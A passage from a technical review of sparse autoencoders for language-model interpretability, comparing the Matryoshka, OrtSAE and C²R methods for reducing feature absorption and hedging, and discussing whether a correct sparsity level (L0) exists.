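| Absorption score | Yes | High | Published results mostly concern spelling, and the score doesn't measure hedging |
| Automated interpretability | No, but needs a language model as judge | Low | Doesn't detect small amounts of mixing |
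| Loss recovered | No | High | Good reconstruction doesn't require correct latents |
| RAVEL and TPP | Yes | Above 400 | The reason for the high values is uncertain |
| SCR | Yes | Moderate | Disagrees with the closely related TPP |
| Recovery of synthetic features | No, features are known | About 25 for F1; 100 better than 20 for directions | The data may not resemble a language model's activations |

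## Training methods that reduce absorption or hedging

Changing the width or L0 usually reduces one error but increases the other, so several groups have changed the loss instead. Matryoshka SAEs require small groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own. OrtSAE and C²R penalise latents whose decoder directions are similar. All three methods mainly target absorption, and a reweighted version of the Matryoshka loss is meant to limit hedging as well.

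### The nested loss of Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last is the full width. For each size $m$, the first $m$ latents must reconstruct the input without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

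The smaller groups are called inner levels. With BatchTopK, the SAE selects its active latents once for the whole dictionary, and every level uses the same activations.

The first toy model of absorption shows why this protects a parent latent. The parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. Suppose that the inner level contains only the parent's latent and the full SAE contains both:

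| Code | Inner error when both features are present | Average inner error | Average error of the full SAE | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the parent's latent is inactive when the child is present, the inner level has no active latent to reconstruct the input with, which adds 0.05 to the average error. With an L1 penalty at both levels, absorption reduces the penalty by only about $0.08\lambda$, so full absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63, whereas the toy model used 0.00003.

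The nested loss is less effective at preventing absorption when the SAE limits the number of active latents. In the earlier example of a parent, its child and an unrelated feature with only two active latents, absorption lowers the error of the full SAE by 1 but raises the error by 1 at every level that contains the parent's latent and not the child's. If there is one such level, the absorbing and faithful codes have the same total loss. If there are several, the faithful code has the lower loss. If both latents are in the innermost level, the nested loss does nothing to prevent absorption.

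This arithmetic fits a test in which Bussmann and colleagues varied the number of levels. SAEs with three levels had more absorption than SAEs with five. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly further but worsened loss recovered and automated interpretability.

### Absorption in trained Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues first trained SAEs on a tree of 20 synthetic features. Parent latents stopped firing when their children fired in the standard SAE, but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE. The comparison wasn't quite even, because they also steered the Matryoshka SAE towards the true L0 of 1.23 during training, a step the paper doesn't list for the standard SAE.

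A more natural example comes from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and still had a latent that fired on all female names.

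The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs also did much better on SCR and TPP, the two tests that zero latents to remove a concept. Training took about 50% longer, though a later comparison measured only 15%. The extra time depends on the number of levels and the implementation.

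The nested loss reduces absorption, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the loss doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Inner levels hedge like narrow SAEs

Chanin and colleagues object that an inner level is itself a narrow SAE, so its loss also rewards hedging. In the example above, an inner latent that represents only the parent has an average error of 0.050. Adding about a quarter as much of the child lowers the error to 0.038. The inner loss therefore keeps the parent's latent firing but also pulls the latent's direction away from the parent.

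In ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging degree was especially high at widths of 4,096 and below, and the innermost level of the Matryoshka SAE in the main test had only 2,048 latents. The inner latents, which are the most exposed to hedging, are also among those that fire most. In another Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for about 22 of the 32 active ones.

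The remedy is to give each level a weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\left(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent's encoder direction, and absorption adds a negative amount. With the right weights, the two should roughly cancel.

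Chanin and colleagues tested different weights on the inner level's loss, using a parent feature that fired on 25% of inputs and three child features that each fired on 15% of the parent's inputs. The inner level had one latent. The parent's latent showed absorption when the inner loss had no weight, and hedging when the inner loss alone determined that latent. A weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary, although training had started from the correct one.

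When the three children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight suited all of them. At the best value, 0.17, the parent's latent still showed slight hedging towards the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest.

### Reweighting the levels on Gemma

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 32,768 latents, an L0 of 40 and five levels, the smallest of which had 128 latents. They gave the outermost level a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant multiplier at each step inwards. A multiplier of 0 gives a standard SAE, and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. They trained ten SAEs at each setting.

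A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than either extreme on TPP, sparse probing and feature splitting, and it still did well on absorption. SCR, which is supposed to measure the same thing as TPP, improved at higher multipliers, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They didn't report hedging degree for these SAEs, so the evidence that reweighting reduces hedging in a language model is indirect.

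An earlier ablation by Bussmann and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Weighting each level by the number of latents it added improved reconstruction but worsened absorption and SCR. Their change was probably much stronger, though. With their usual five levels, this rule gives the innermost level about 6% of the outermost level's weight, whereas a multiplier of 0.75 gives it 32%. A mild reduction in the inner levels' weights could therefore help even if a large one brings absorption back.

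In another ablation, they stopped the errors of larger levels from influencing the latents of smaller ones, so the innermost level trained as a fully separate narrow SAE. Absorption improved at low L0, but sparse probing, SCR and loss recovered all got worse, which fits the hedging account.

### OrtSAE and the penalty on similar directions

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reconstruction loss unchanged and adds a penalty on similar decoder directions. When a child latent fully absorbs a parent feature perpendicular to the child feature, its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that of the parent's latent, so the penalty should discourage absorption.

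The method also targets feature composition, in which one latent represents a combination such as "red square" instead of leaving "red" and "square" to separate latents. At each training step, the algorithm:

1. Divides the latents at random into chunks. With 65,536 latents, there are eight chunks of 8,192.
2. Finds, for each latent, the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any other in the same chunk.
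3. Squares these cosines, averages them over all latents and adds the result to the loss with a coefficient of 0.25.

For $h$ latents in equal chunks, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big(\max_{j \in C(i),\, j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\Big)^2$$

where $C(i)$ is the chunk that contains latent $i$. The chunks avoid comparing every pair at every step, and because they change each time, any two latents eventually meet. Computing the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the coefficient, gave similar results and made training 11% longer than for BatchTopK. With 64 chunks the increase was 4%.

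On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, the paper reports 65% less absorption and 15% less composition than with BatchTopK. The first figure corresponds to a fall from about 0.26 to 0.09. A separate test of the number of chunks gives absorption rates of about 0.15 to 0.20 at the same L0, so the gain may be smaller. Results at layer 20 of two models, again with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, are more detailed:

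| Model | Method | Variance explained | Absorption | Composition | Nearest-neighbour cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.354 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.112 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.461 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.323 | 0.149 |
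| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.316 | 0.107 |

To measure composition, Korznikov and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions. The more of the directions' variance this SAE explains, the more the latents are built from shared parts. The last column is the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbor.

OrtSAE kept nearly all of BatchTopK's reconstruction quality and more than halved absorption, but Matryoshka SAEs had far less absorption still. One likely reason is that absorption can occur between latents that overlap very little. In Gemma Scope, the "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for S, and the main S latent had about 0.6. If the two latents share only that direction, their cosine is about 0.07. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.08 with its nearest neighbour among 8,192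 others, so OrtSAE's penalty on cosine similarity would hardly act on this pair.

The penalty also ignores how often latents fire, while the incentive to absorb grows with how often the child is present.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a broader penalty for TopK SAEs, which applies to the squared overlaps of all pairs, not only nearest neighbours. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines both ideas in a two-level SAE. The top level must reconstruct the input by itself, and a further penalty pushes the encoder direction of each top-level latent to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others.

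### C²R and consistency across a batch

C²R, short for cross-sample consistency regularisation, also looks for latents with similar directions, but it takes their activations into account. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, collect each latent's activations over a training batch into a vector $\mathbf{z}_i$. They then find its nearest neighbour $j$ in decoder direction and add the penalty

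$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2 + \|\mathbf{z}_j\|_2\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if it is negative. The search uses the same chunks and five-step interval as OrtSAE.

An L1 penalty is lower for the absorbed code than for the faithful one, and the sum in brackets is meant to reverse this. In a batch of 100 inputs from the toy model, 20 with the parent alone and 5 with both features, the sum of the two vector lengths is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ for the faithful code and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$ for the absorbed one.

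That holds for full absorption but not for every partial amount. If $\alpha$ is the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent supplies, the sum rises with $\alpha$ only when

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B}+1}$$

Here $A$ is the sum of the parent's squared activations on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the sum of the child's squared activations. In the toy model, $A = 20$ and $B = 5$, so the sum is lowest at $\alpha = 1/3$, and minimising it would produce partial absorption. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in a trained SAE met the condition. The median ratio $A/B$ was about 82, which gives a threshold of about 0.10.

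The factor $\rho_i^2$ closes this gap in the toy model because it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular, so the full penalty favours the faithful code at every $\alpha$. C²R acts there largely as an orthogonality penalty that is stronger for latents that fire often or strongly.

Jin and colleagues compared the methods with 65,536 latents and L0 values from 60 to 120. These are the results at an L0 of 100, averaged over five training runs for Gemma:

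| Model and layer | Method | KL score | Absorption | Nearest-neighbour cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.191 | 0.333 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.036 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.082 | 0.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | C²R | 0.963 | 0.066 | 0.099 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | BatchTopK | 0.986 | 0.147 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | Matryoshka | 0.985 | 0.035 | 0.180 |
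| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | OrtSAE | 0.986 | 0.098 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | C²R | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.082 |

The KL score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's next-token predictions. It is 1 if the predictions don't change and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than replacing the activation with zeros.

The paper reports that C²R had the lowest absorption in these tests, but its tables show lower rates for Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma and Llama. C²R had the lowest rate on Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK was below 1%, so that test barely distinguishes the methods. On Gemma, the 95% confidence intervals of C²R and OrtSAE overlap. C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is clearer on Llama, but that result comes from one SAE per method.

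Jin and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to 5, which did not affect reconstruction. Raising it to 10 reduced absorption further, to 0.043, but lowered the KL score to 0.952. They report that C²R adds slightly more training time than OrtSAE. About 4.6% of latents were dead in their OrtSAE, compared with 0.9% for C²R and 0.1% for BatchTopK. They also warn that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are naturally similar.

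### Tied weights on language models

Tying the encoder weights to the decoder weights prevented absorption in the basic toy model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used tied weights in 2023 in some of the first SAEs trained on language models, before anyone had described absorption. None of the comparisons above includes a tied SAE, so they don't show whether tying lowers absorption in a language model. Chanin and colleagues start their language-model SAEs with identical encoder and decoder directions, but let training change them separately.

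There is reason to expect tied weights to do worse in superposition, because an encoder seems to need directions that can differ from the decoder's to tell similar features apart. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined SAEs trained on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. The more similar a latent's decoder direction was to another latent's, the more its encoder and decoder directions differed. Tying also can't rule out absorption in TopK SAEs, as the earlier two-feature example showed.

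### Comparisons at a low L0

The figures above come from sparse autoencoders with L0 values of 40, 70 and 100. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which most of these tests used, decoder similarity and sparse probing had indicated a best L0 of about 200 to 250. Part of the methods' advantage may therefore come from comparison with a baseline that has too few active latents.

The baseline's absorption rate is lower at higher L0, which leaves less for a method to remove. For BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on that layer, the rate was 0.49 at an L0 of 40, about 0.26 at 70 and 0.19 at 100. These values come from three papers, and the first used different training text. But Jin and colleagues got 0.19 on both kinds of text, so the text probably explains little of the difference. A method that removes most absorption can lower the rate by 0.44 at an L0 of 40, but by less than 0.2 at 100. This may partly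 explain why Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage above an L0 of 200 in *SAEBench*.

A low L0 can also make a good method look worse, because mixing features improves reconstruction when L0 is low. The two percentage points of variance that Matryoshka SAEs lose at an L0 of 40 could result from reducing absorption or from hedging in the inner levels.

Testing all methods at one higher L0 wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because methods can differ in their best L0. JumpReLU SAEs, for example, declined less than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was very high. A fairer comparison would cover L0 values up to at least 250 and use each method's results near its best L0.

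### When training lowers the diagnostic directly

OrtSAE and C²R use penalties designed to reduce the similarity between decoder directions. Because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses that similarity to detect mixing, the penalties probably make it less informative. Neither paper tests whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ still identifies a good L0 in SAEs trained this way. Both papers also report the cosine with the nearest neighbour, whereas $c_{\text{dec}}$ averages over all pairs.

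Their results show that low similarity doesn't guarantee low absorption. At layer 20 of Gemma, OrtSAE had a lower nearest-neighbour cosine similarity than the Matryoshka SAE but about six times as much absorption. Absorption can also fall while similarity rises. In an ablation of C²R, Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours. Absorption fell from 0.059 to 0.026, but the cosine similarity rose from 0.099 to 0.566 and reconstruction got worse.

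The same caution applies to claims about composition. Jin and colleagues measure composition by the nearest-neighbour cosine, which C²R's loss also contains. A low cosine is better evidence of reduced composition in Matryoshka SAEs, whose loss has no similarity term. Korznikov and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions, which is a somewhat more independent check.

The penalties may also do little to reduce hedging. If only one latent contains part of a missing feature, no other latent has to point in a similar direction. Even two latents that each contain 0.3 units of the missing feature have a cosine similarity of only 0.083, about the level expected between neighbouring latents by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present OrtSAE as a way to avoid the hedging of Matryoshka SAEs, and it does lack their narrow inner levels. But they didn't measure its degree of hedging, and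 it may hedge as much as a BatchTopK SAE of the same width.

### Choosing a method

A Matryoshka SAE is the best-supported choice for detecting every case of a broad concept, since it had the lowest absorption on Gemma and Llama. A multiplier of 0.75 is a reasonable starting point for the level weights. The hedging measurements suggest making the smallest level larger than 4,096 latents, although the papers above didn't test that for Matryoshka SAEs. Features that share the innermost level can still absorb each other, so the parent concepts that matter should be tested for absorption.

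The choice is less clear when the aim is a clean direction for each feature. C²R on a wide BatchTopK SAE reduces overlap between latents, keeps reconstruction intact and avoids the narrow levels that are prone to hedging. But Matryoshka SAEs did better on tests of removing one concept without damaging others. At an L0 of 100 on Gemma, they scored 0.117 on SCR and 0.037 on TPP, compared with 0.105 and 0.023 for C²R and 0.035 and 0.005 for BatchTopK. For steering with particular latents, it is therefore worth trying both methods on the concepts involved.

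With OrtSAE or C²R, it is safer to search for the best L0 using BatchTopK SAEs trained without the penalty, where $c_{\text{dec}}$ keeps its usual meaning. Adding the penalty may change the best L0, so the choice should be checked on the final SAE with k-sparse probes.

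## Whether a correct sparsity level exists

Every search for L0 assumes that there is a right value to find. That could mean several things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A language model has a definite set of features, so it has a true L0 | SAEs don't converge on common features, however good their training |
| Each SAE has a best L0, which depends on its width and training data | Sound tests of whether latents match features favour different L0 values for the same SAE |
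| L0 is only a setting, and the right value is whatever suits the use | The same L0 does best on many unrelated tasks |

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop the idea of a definite set of features into a mathematical theory. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also assume true features, but they look only for the correct L0 "for an SAE on a given training distribution". They say most practitioners treat L0 as a neutral setting, though this may be more a habit than a position many researchers would defend. Karvonen and colleagues come close to that position when they conclude that no L0 is best for every task, but their conclusion doesn't rule out a definite set of features.

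Even if a true L0 existed, it wouldn't be the best setting for every SAE, since a narrow SAE does better at a lower value. Any single score peaks at some L0, whether or not the model has definite features, so the claim that each SAE has a best L0 is meaningful only if different tests of correctness peak at about the same value. The criteria compared earlier give widely different values, but several of them, such as reconstruction, don't test correctness.

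### What a true L0 requires

Counting the features active on an input requires a clear difference between active and inactive, a definite list of features, and a single direction for each feature. The toy models have all of these by construction.

A language model may have no clear boundary between active and inactive features. Suppose that 200 features are active on an average input and that their strengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so weak activations are common. Counting only strengths above 0.1 gives 181 active features, and counting only those above 0.5 gives 121. The true L0 then depends on the threshold. In the toy model with JumpReLU, L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties. A similar plateau in a language model would be good evidence of a clear boundary.

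The list of features may also have no end, if the model represents ever rarer concepts. A correct L0 could still exist, because L0 counts the features active at the same time, not the total number. An SAE would need unlimited width to represent an unlimited list, but only a few of those features might be active on any one input.

Whether that is so depends on how quickly firing rates fall. If the $i$-th most common feature fires on a share $1/i$ of inputs, the 32,768 most common features give an L0 of about 11.0, the first million give 14.4, and L0 grows without limit as more features are included. If the share is $1/i^2$, L0 never exceeds 1.65. Even in the first case, an SAE of a given width can have a best L0, because the firing rates of the features it represents have a finite sum.

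The size of the model doesn't usefully limit the number of features either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the assumption that a layer represents features linearly from the assumption that later layers can read them linearly. Even if both hold, the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

### Features that are not single directions

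Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found circular representations of some concepts. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. An SAE could have one latent for each day, with one active at a time, or it could use three directions 120 degrees apart, because any point on the circle is a positive combination of at most two of them. If one of the three directions points at a particular day, the other six days each need two active latents, for an average of 1.86. Both codes are exact, so the circle alone doesn't determine whether the day of the week should add 1 or 1.86 to L0.

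Peng and colleagues reply that one-dimensional features can produce circular representations if their activations are correlated. They found small sets of SAE latents that recovered curved structures for dates and colour codes. A model with circular representations could therefore still use a definite list of one-dimensional features, but these results don't show that it does.

The number of latents can differ from the number of features even in one dimension. Some latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 fire on 10% to 50% of inputs and form pairs that point in opposite directions. Dorrell shows why an SAE with a weak L1 penalty would represent a single quantity with such a pair. If the quantity is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the best dictionary uses one latent for high values and another for low ones. These pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can take negative values, so they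 come from the SAE's design rather than from two features in the model.

### How much the Donoho–Elad theorem guarantees

Even with a definite list of features, the same activation might have several equally sparse codes. A theorem that Donoho and Elad published in 2003 rules this out when few enough latents are active. It uses the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. If an activation has an exact code with $k$ active latents and

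$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other code in that dictionary reconstructs it exactly with $k$ or fewer.

The proof is by contradiction. If two different codes, each with at most $k$ active latents, gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. This is impossible if the directions overlap so little that $(2k - 1)\mu < 1$, which is the condition above rearranged.

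For an SAE with $h$ latents in $d$ dimensions, the Welch bound sets a lower limit on the coherence:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{h-d}{d(h-1)}}$$

The SAEs in the Gemma 2 2B sweeps had 32,768 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so $\mu$ is at least about 0.020. Even if the directions were spread as evenly as the bound allows, the theorem would guarantee uniqueness only up to 25 active latents. With random directions, the largest cosine among the 537 million pairs would be about 0.125, and the theorem would guarantee uniqueness only up to four. Both limits are far below the best L0 in those sweeps, which was about 200.

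The theorem guarantees that a code is unique below the threshold but doesn't settle whether one above it is unique, because the threshold is calculated from only the most similar pair of directions, on the assumption that all the others could be just as similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore overstate the result when they describe it as establishing that a code is unique only below the threshold.

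The theorem covers only four active latents, which is cautious for random directions. Any 2,304 random directions in 2,304 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so exact codes are unique up to 1,152 active latents.

Exact uniqueness isn't enough in practice, because an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly and a quite different code might do almost as well. Peng and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, a lower restricted isometry property. For every combination $\mathbf{v}$ of at most $2k$ latents, it requires

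$$\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{v}\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|_2$$

for a fixed $\gamma > 0$, so two very different codes can't produce nearly the same activation. Random directions meet this condition with high probability if the number of dimensions is large enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size, but it also depends on $k$ and $\gamma$. An L0 of 200 may therefore be compatible with unique codes, but a model's feature directions aren't random, and related concepts may overlap far more.

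### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

These results assume the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Wu and Yu (2018) showed that a dictionary can be locally identifiable when the number of active features is on the order of $1/\mu^2$. Locally identifiable means that the correct dictionary is a local optimum of the training objective. The value of $1/\mu^2$ is about 2,480 for the smallest possible coherence and about 64 for random directions. An L0 of 200 lies between these values, and the result contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't settle the question for Gemma.

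Dorrell describes another result, by Cui and colleagues, showing that SAEs recover features when the features are extremely sparse and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. If the second condition applies to every pair, the result can't cover a large dictionary, because at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can avoid positive dot products. For Gemma 2 2B, that limit is 4,608.

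Dorrell's condition rules out nested latents in an optimal L1 dictionary. It allows two sparse, independent features with any angle between their directions, because each takes its full range of values while the other is inactive. The condition is necessary for an optimal dictionary but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't prove that the latents are the model's features.

Peng and colleagues prove uniqueness for a whole dictionary under stronger assumptions. Suppose that $M$ features describe every activation exactly, with at most $K$ active at once, and that their directions satisfy the above condition on combinations. Suppose also that every set of $K$ features occurs together, in sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other exact dictionary that meets the condition can have the same size and the same $K$, and none of any size can have a smaller $K$. One with fewer than $M$ latents must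 use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

Their analogy is a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is convenient until the person has to describe a tree on its own and needs a second word for "no sidewalk". If all combinations occur, separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree" are more efficient.

The result gives a precise sense in which a model could have a definite sparsity. But $K$ is the largest number of features active on any input, whereas L0 is an average and could be much lower. The result also requires every set of features to occur together, which is unrealistic for language, since "labrador" never appears without "dog". And because the proof assumes that a sparse linear description exists, it can't show that a language model has one.

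### Whether wider SAEs keep the same features

If SAEs were finding a definite list of features, a wider SAE should keep the features that a narrower one found and add rarer ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence against this from Leask and colleagues (2025). They compared latents across widths by decoder cosine and found no canonical units, meaning no single set of units common to SAEs of different sizes.

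Dorrell gives a theoretical reason to expect disagreement. When two features are active together, one latent pointing along their sum has a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents, as in the toy model of absorption. With unlimited width, adding latents for particular combinations therefore lowers the loss, which is lowest with at most one active latent per input, however many features the model uses. Splitting stops only when every activation lies close to the decoder offset or on a ray from it that already has a latent.

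Real SAEs are far too narrow to reach this limit, but the limit shows that widening an L1 SAE isn't enough to make its L0 approach the true L0.

Peng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that a dictionary with $m$ latents, fewer than the number of features, recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, the sum adds up these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks, so more of the common features meet the condition. The guarantee is weak because, if firing rates fall as $1/i^2$, quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles the number of features guaranteed, although more were recovered in simulations.

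The two theories allow different dictionaries. Dorrell's wide dictionary contains many nearly identical directions, which the condition on combinations excludes. SAE training doesn't enforce that condition, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a trained SAE avoids such a dictionary. Peng and colleagues also limit the number of active latents to the correct $K$ instead of penalising activity. Their theorem describes what happens at the correct sparsity but gives no way to find that sparsity.

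They tested the prediction on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the width increased. About 73% of the directions in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every wider SAE, compared with 69% for Nemotron. Between pairs of SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched. Principal components, a standard alternative that finds the directions of greatest variance, mostly had no matches, and at most 15% of them matched.

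Many latents thus persist across widths, which counts against the idea that each width produces an unrelated dictionary. But a match required a cosine of only 0.7. A latent for a child feature alone has a cosine of 0.71 with one that has also fully absorbed a perpendicular parent, and the two would therefore count as a match. So the test can't show that the persistent directions are free of absorption. Embedding models may also differ from the internal layers of a language model that generates text.

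The best SAE, and so possibly the best L0, also appears to depend on the training distribution. For example, one of the nested pairs that Dorrell found on code includes a latent that fires on islands and beaches in ordinary web text but on nested indentation in code.

### Parents that disappear and return

Hierarchical features are the sharpest conflict between the theories, since Dorrell's optimal L1 dictionaries can't contain a parent and its child as separate latents. Peng and colleagues predict that a parent lost through splitting should return in a sufficiently large SAE with the right sparsity. They tested this with a latent for texts that start with "a", measuring how often it fired for four of the two-letter beginnings that it should cover:

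| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, most of the firing moved to latents that combined "a" with a particular second letter. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest ones, the drop disappeared. Too strict a limit on active latents apparently caused the drop, which had looked like an effect of width.

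One proof for hierarchical features shows that an SAE can recover when each feature fires, but not always its direction. If a child feature always appears with its parent, the SAE can subtract half of the parent's direction from the child's and make the parent's latent fire more strongly to compensate. The reconstruction and the number of active latents (L0) stay the same, so even the right L0 wouldn't determine the child's direction.

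The proof also assumes that a child feature can be more strongly active than its parent. If the parent is active at 0.5 and the child at 1, a child latent that had absorbed the parent with equal weight would add 0.5 too much of the parent. The parent's latent would have to fire at −0.5 to correct this, but an SAE doesn't allow negative activations. This obstacle to absorption is absent when the parent and child are always equally active, as in the basic toy model of absorption.

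### Latents that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different latents. This is a more direct problem for the idea that there is a definite list of features, because the SAEs have the same width, training data and sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs trained with different seeds across several models, layers, widths and training methods. The latents that recurred across seeds accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable latents had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. As a group, however, they occupied similar low-dimensional regions of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divided those regions differently.

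Such a division can change L0. Suppose one SAE represents a plane with the directions $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, and another with $(\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\mathbf{f}_1-\mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt{2}$. An activation along $\mathbf{f}_1$ needs one latent in the first SAE and two in the second. If nothing in the model favours either pair, that plane has no true L0. The stable latents could still correspond to definite features, so the evidence is compatible with a list of features that is definite for common ones and ambiguous for rare ones.

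How much SAEs disagree also depends on how one compares them. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even if two SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly, a latent from one and a latent from the other can have identical decoder directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions. They therefore use a method that can divide one latent among several counterparts. It weights each latent by its energy, the average square of its activation, and matches the energy of one SAE to that of the other with the least total mismatch. Latents that fire together count as less mismatched.

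Two SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". 99% of one latent's energy went to the other, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's energy. The two latents are therefore the same feature only to a degree.

On GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger children's-story model, the weakest latents carried about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between seeds. The strongest carried about half of the energy and accounted for 16% to 29%. This fits the finding that unstable latents individually have little effect, though a low-energy latent can still matter to someone looking for a rare concept.

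Too little training data is another possible cause of instability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as matched if its encoder and decoder directions were both close to those of the same latent in the reference. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the reference at the smaller sizes.

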